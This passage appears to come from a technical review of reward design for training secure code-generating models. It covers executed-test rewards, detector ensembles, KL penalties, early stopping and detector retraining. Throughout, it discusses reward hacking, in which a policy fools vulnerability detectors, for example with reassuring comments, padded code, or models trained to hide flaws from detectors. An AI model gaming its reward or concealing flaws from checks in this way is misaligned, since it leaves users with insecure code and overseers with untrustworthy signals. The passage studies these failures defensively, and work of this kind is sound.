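Some weaknesses leave no visible trace in a single run. A password-reset token from a predictable generator looks as random as one from a secure generator, and a race condition may appear only under particular timing. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train detectors on code labeled by working exploits. They report that their exploit checks also miss flaws that depend on stored state, require several steps or build up over several commits.

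Running the scripts also takes time. Le and colleagues' general settings use 5 to 10 scripts per function, so the 262,000 rollouts of one training run would require 1.3 to 2.6 million executions. If each took a second, they would take 15 to 30 days of computing, though many can run in parallel. The code must also be runnable, which is a problem for prompts like SecCoderX's that come without a project or tests.

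### Combining FALCON with a weaker reward

Le and colleagues also trained policies on the average of two security rewards. The table gives final Func-Sec@1 in percent and the change, in points, from the better of the two rewards used alone:

| Combined reward | 3B policy | Change | 7B policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25 | +8.0 | 70.87 | +2.2 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | +2.7 | 77.26 | +8.6 |
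| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | −0.7 | 56.89 | −0.2 |

Every combination with FALCON outperformed both of its components, while averaging the static analyzer with the learned scorer brought no improvement. The held-out set has 164 tasks, so the two larger gains amount to 13 or 14 tasks and the two smaller ones to about four, which could be due to chance. It is also unclear why FALCON worked better with REAL at 3B but with SecCodePRM at 7B.

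FALCON may help because its score is averaged with its partner's. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a program with a confirmed violation gets a security reward of at most 0.5, and a program that passes the scripts gets at least 0.5. Errors in the partner's score therefore can't give a program with a confirmed violation a higher security reward than one that passes. The partner's score can still separate rollouts that FALCON scores alike, which would otherwise provide no training signal about security.

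This protection disappears on prompts where the scripts find nothing in any of the eight rollouts. FALCON then adds the same amount to each rollout's reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Averaging with FALCON also shrinks the partner's scores, but dividing by the standard deviation reverses this. The policy can therefore exploit the partner's mistakes on those prompts as easily as if FALCON were absent. Le and colleagues did not include a run that averaged FALCON with random scores, which would show how much of the gain comes from the security information in the partner's scores.

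### Ensembles of learned rewards

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Here is a made-up example with two detectors, where higher scores mean "more secure" and the penalty is twice the variance:

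| Program | Detector A | Detector B | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a placeholder | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Joins strings, fools A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Joins strings, fools both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Ranking by the mean of the two detectors' scores puts the program that fools only detector A above the secure program, while the two conservative rules put the secure program first. No rule helps against a program that fools both detectors.

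Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and treated a much larger model's scores as the truth. In some experiments, they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When the policy's answer was the best of many samples, both conservative rules prevented overoptimization, but averaging the five scores did not if the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it completely only with a small KL penalty.

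Le and colleagues cite this work and note that combining REAL with SecCodePRM brought no similar benefit. But they averaged the two scores, so their result isn't evidence against the conservative rules. A plausible reason for the failure is that the two rewards make the same mistakes, since both are computed from source code without running it. How often this happens is unknown.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors cancel the benefit of averaging. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation ρ, then

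variance of the mean error = variance of one judge's error × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Averaging the scores of two judges halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by 10% if the correlation is 0.8. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits of real reward models, four models were together worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives extra credit for comments, the scores look the same as they would if commented programs really were more secure. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the judges, such as the results of running tests on the programs.

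Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. They pretrained five small language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Ensembles of separately pretrained models resisted exploitation better than ensembles fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and both did better than single models. Yet summarizers trained for factual accuracy with an ensemble still wrote summaries that were too short, because every member of the ensemble rewarded short summaries.

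An ensemble of existing vulnerability detectors would have little of this diversity. SecCoderX's detector and SecCodePRM both started from Qwen models and learned from PrimeVul, so they probably share some labeling errors.

Conservative rules also increase false alarms. Suppose two detectors each miss 40% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flag 30% of secure ones, with independent errors. If a program must pass both, only 16% of vulnerable programs pass, but 51% of secure ones fail. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate rises only from 30 to 33 percentage points. The main benefit is that a program can no longer earn the reward by fooling just one detector.

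A five-member ensemble also takes about five times as much computing per verdict. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computing needed by giving one shared model several output layers, and reports protection as good as a full ensemble's in initial experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest caution, because the output layers all rely on the same pretraining.

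None of the secure-code training runs described here used a conservative ensemble of detectors.

### Limiting how far the policy drifts

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best possible policy multiplies the original odds of each kind of program by

exp(reward advantage / β)

Suppose a quarter of the untrained policy's lookup functions use placeholders, the detector has a net score of 0.21, and security counts for half the reward, which gives placeholders a reward advantage of 0.105. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, the best policy uses them in 36% of its programs. With a perfect detector, it would use them in 80%. A cosmetic habit that adds 21 percentage points to the chance of being cleared by the detector would also rise from 25% to 36%. The penalty restrains useful and useless changes equally, and it keeps the policy close to the untrained one, which often writes vulnerable code.

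Coste and colleagues found that a single reward model needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which noticeably reduced performance. With a conservative ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. These values depend on the scale of the rewards, so they don't carry over directly to security training.

Le and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which would set practically no limit in the example above, and did not test larger values. Wu and colleagues' length and syntax terms also keep the policy close to its original answers, but the results in their ablation were mixed.

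### Stopping before the decline

If held-out security rises and then falls, developers can keep the policy from the peak. They only need to check the policy regularly during training on a set of tasks with executed tests. This could have been tried on the 3B policies that declined late in Le and colleagues' training, but the paper reports final scores. None of the training runs described here compares a stopping rule with training to the end.

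Developers also need separate tasks for choosing the stopping point and for the final evaluation, because the highest score is partly due to luck. With 164 tasks and a score near 40%, the standard error is about 4 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 6 points too high on average. Checkpoints tested on the same tasks have correlated errors, which reduces this bias.

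Stopping training early avoids later damage, but it can't make a weak reward more informative. If the detector's net score is near zero, security may never improve enough during training to make an early checkpoint worth keeping.

### Abstaining when the verdict is uncertain

A detector could also abstain on unclear programs, but the effect depends on the reward those programs receive. Suppose a detector clears two of eight rollouts, flags three and abstains on three. If abstentions earn 1, as under FALCON, GRPO gives those three programs an advantage of +0.77 and reinforces them along with the cleared ones. If training excludes them from the group instead, the cleared programs get +1.22 and the flagged ones get −0.82.

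FALCON's default avoids penalizing good code, but it also reinforces some vulnerable programs that the scripts failed to test. Le and colleagues did not report how often their training rewards came from uncertain verdicts or missing evidence, and they did not compare FALCON's default with leaving those cases out.

Abstention works only if some signal predicts when the detector is likely to be wrong. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's paired test, the models' probability of answering "yes" was no better than chance, so a threshold on it would discard correct and incorrect verdicts almost at random. Disagreement within an ensemble is an alternative signal, but it misses errors that the members share.

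### Retraining the detector on new programs

A detector can stay accurate as the policy changes if developers regularly sample the policy's latest programs, label them and train the detector on them. The labels should come from running the programs, because another judge might make the same mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit.

Pahwa and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They trained detectors based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B against models that hide known types of weakness in working code, and they ran exploits to confirm the labels. They then tested the detectors on four applications that were not used in training. The net scores in this table follow from the published balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of secure code that the detector clears:

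| Training | Balanced accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 12 |
| Fine-tuning on fixed data | 59.3% | 19 |
| Against an opponent that never changes | 60.8% | 22 |
| Against an opponent that adapts | 64.8% | 30 |

The adapting opponent clearly helped. The experiment also gives direct evidence that a fixed detector loses accuracy when a model is trained to hide flaws from it. The share of hidden weaknesses that escaped the original detector rose from 19% to 37% during training, while an average of 14% escaped detectors that kept learning. A code policy isn't trained specifically to hide flaws, so its detector might lose accuracy more slowly.

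The improvement was much larger on the application used in training, where the net score reached 74 points. Retraining on one policy's rollouts might likewise produce a detector that works well on those programs and poorly on others, which may be acceptable for a reward. Pahwa and colleagues did not use their detector to train a code-writing policy, and none of the security training runs described here included retraining the reward model.

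### Testing a detector before training on it

A useful first test is a set of vulnerable functions and their fixes. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend reporting all four pair outcomes and the net score with a confidence interval, and never an F1 score on its own. They calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing pairs at random with replacement many times and recalculating the score. A good approximation for n pairs is

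margin of error = 1.96 × √((pair-correct + reversed − net score²) / n)

For example, a detector that labels both members of a pair correctly in 25% of pairs and reverses both labels in 15% has a net score of 10 points. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is 12 points, so the detector may be no better than guessing. With 1,000 pairs, the margin falls to 4 points.

The test should use the same output format and length limit as training. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens, 19% of its answers contained no verdict, compared with 0.6% at 4,096 tokens. If a missing verdict counts as "secure", a tight limit can cause code to be rewarded without a verdict and without anyone noticing.

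Developers should also test the detector on generated code. Before training the policy, they can have it write several programs for each task in a set that comes with security tests, run those tests, and compare the results with the detector's verdicts. They should compare programs written for the same prompt, as GRPO does. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 chatbot prompts in which a judge's overall correlation with the correct labels greatly overstated its ability to choose among answers to the same prompt.

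The sample should include programs that don't work. Tessa and colleagues describe a program that called a method its input object did not have. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the program secure, but it failed as soon as it ran. They therefore recommend testing security and function together.

They also recommend reporting results for each CWE, since an average can hide a type of weakness that the detector never catches. Pahwa and colleagues' results support this: training on more applications and types of weakness raised the detector's average balanced accuracy on unseen applications by 3 points, but raised its accuracy on broken authorization by 7. However, reporting each CWE separately requires many programs. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a margin of 20 points on the net score requires about 31 vulnerable and 31 secure programs per CWE, or roughly 1,500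 programs for SecCoderX's 24 CWEs.

For language-model judges, Tessa and colleagues give four pieces of calibration advice:

- establish the correct answers with conventional analyzers and manual checks
- measure the judge's precision and detection rate against both static and dynamic tools
- test it on prompts designed to mislead it
- report its confidence and uncertainty

The first needs a qualification, because their own audit found that static analyzers greatly overstate security. When an analyzer and an executed attack disagree, the attack is the better evidence. The third matters most for a reward, since the policy controls the comments and layout of the code the judge reads. Developers can add a comment claiming the input is safe, or pad a program with unused code, and measure how often the verdict changes.

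Best-of-n sampling can test a detector before training and takes less compute than a training run. If the held-out score falls as the detector chooses among more programs per task, the detector is unlikely to be a reliable reward for reinforcement learning. A good result is weaker evidence, because SecCodePRM was useful for ranking but was a poor training reward. Developers therefore need to repeat the executed tests on fresh rollouts throughout training.
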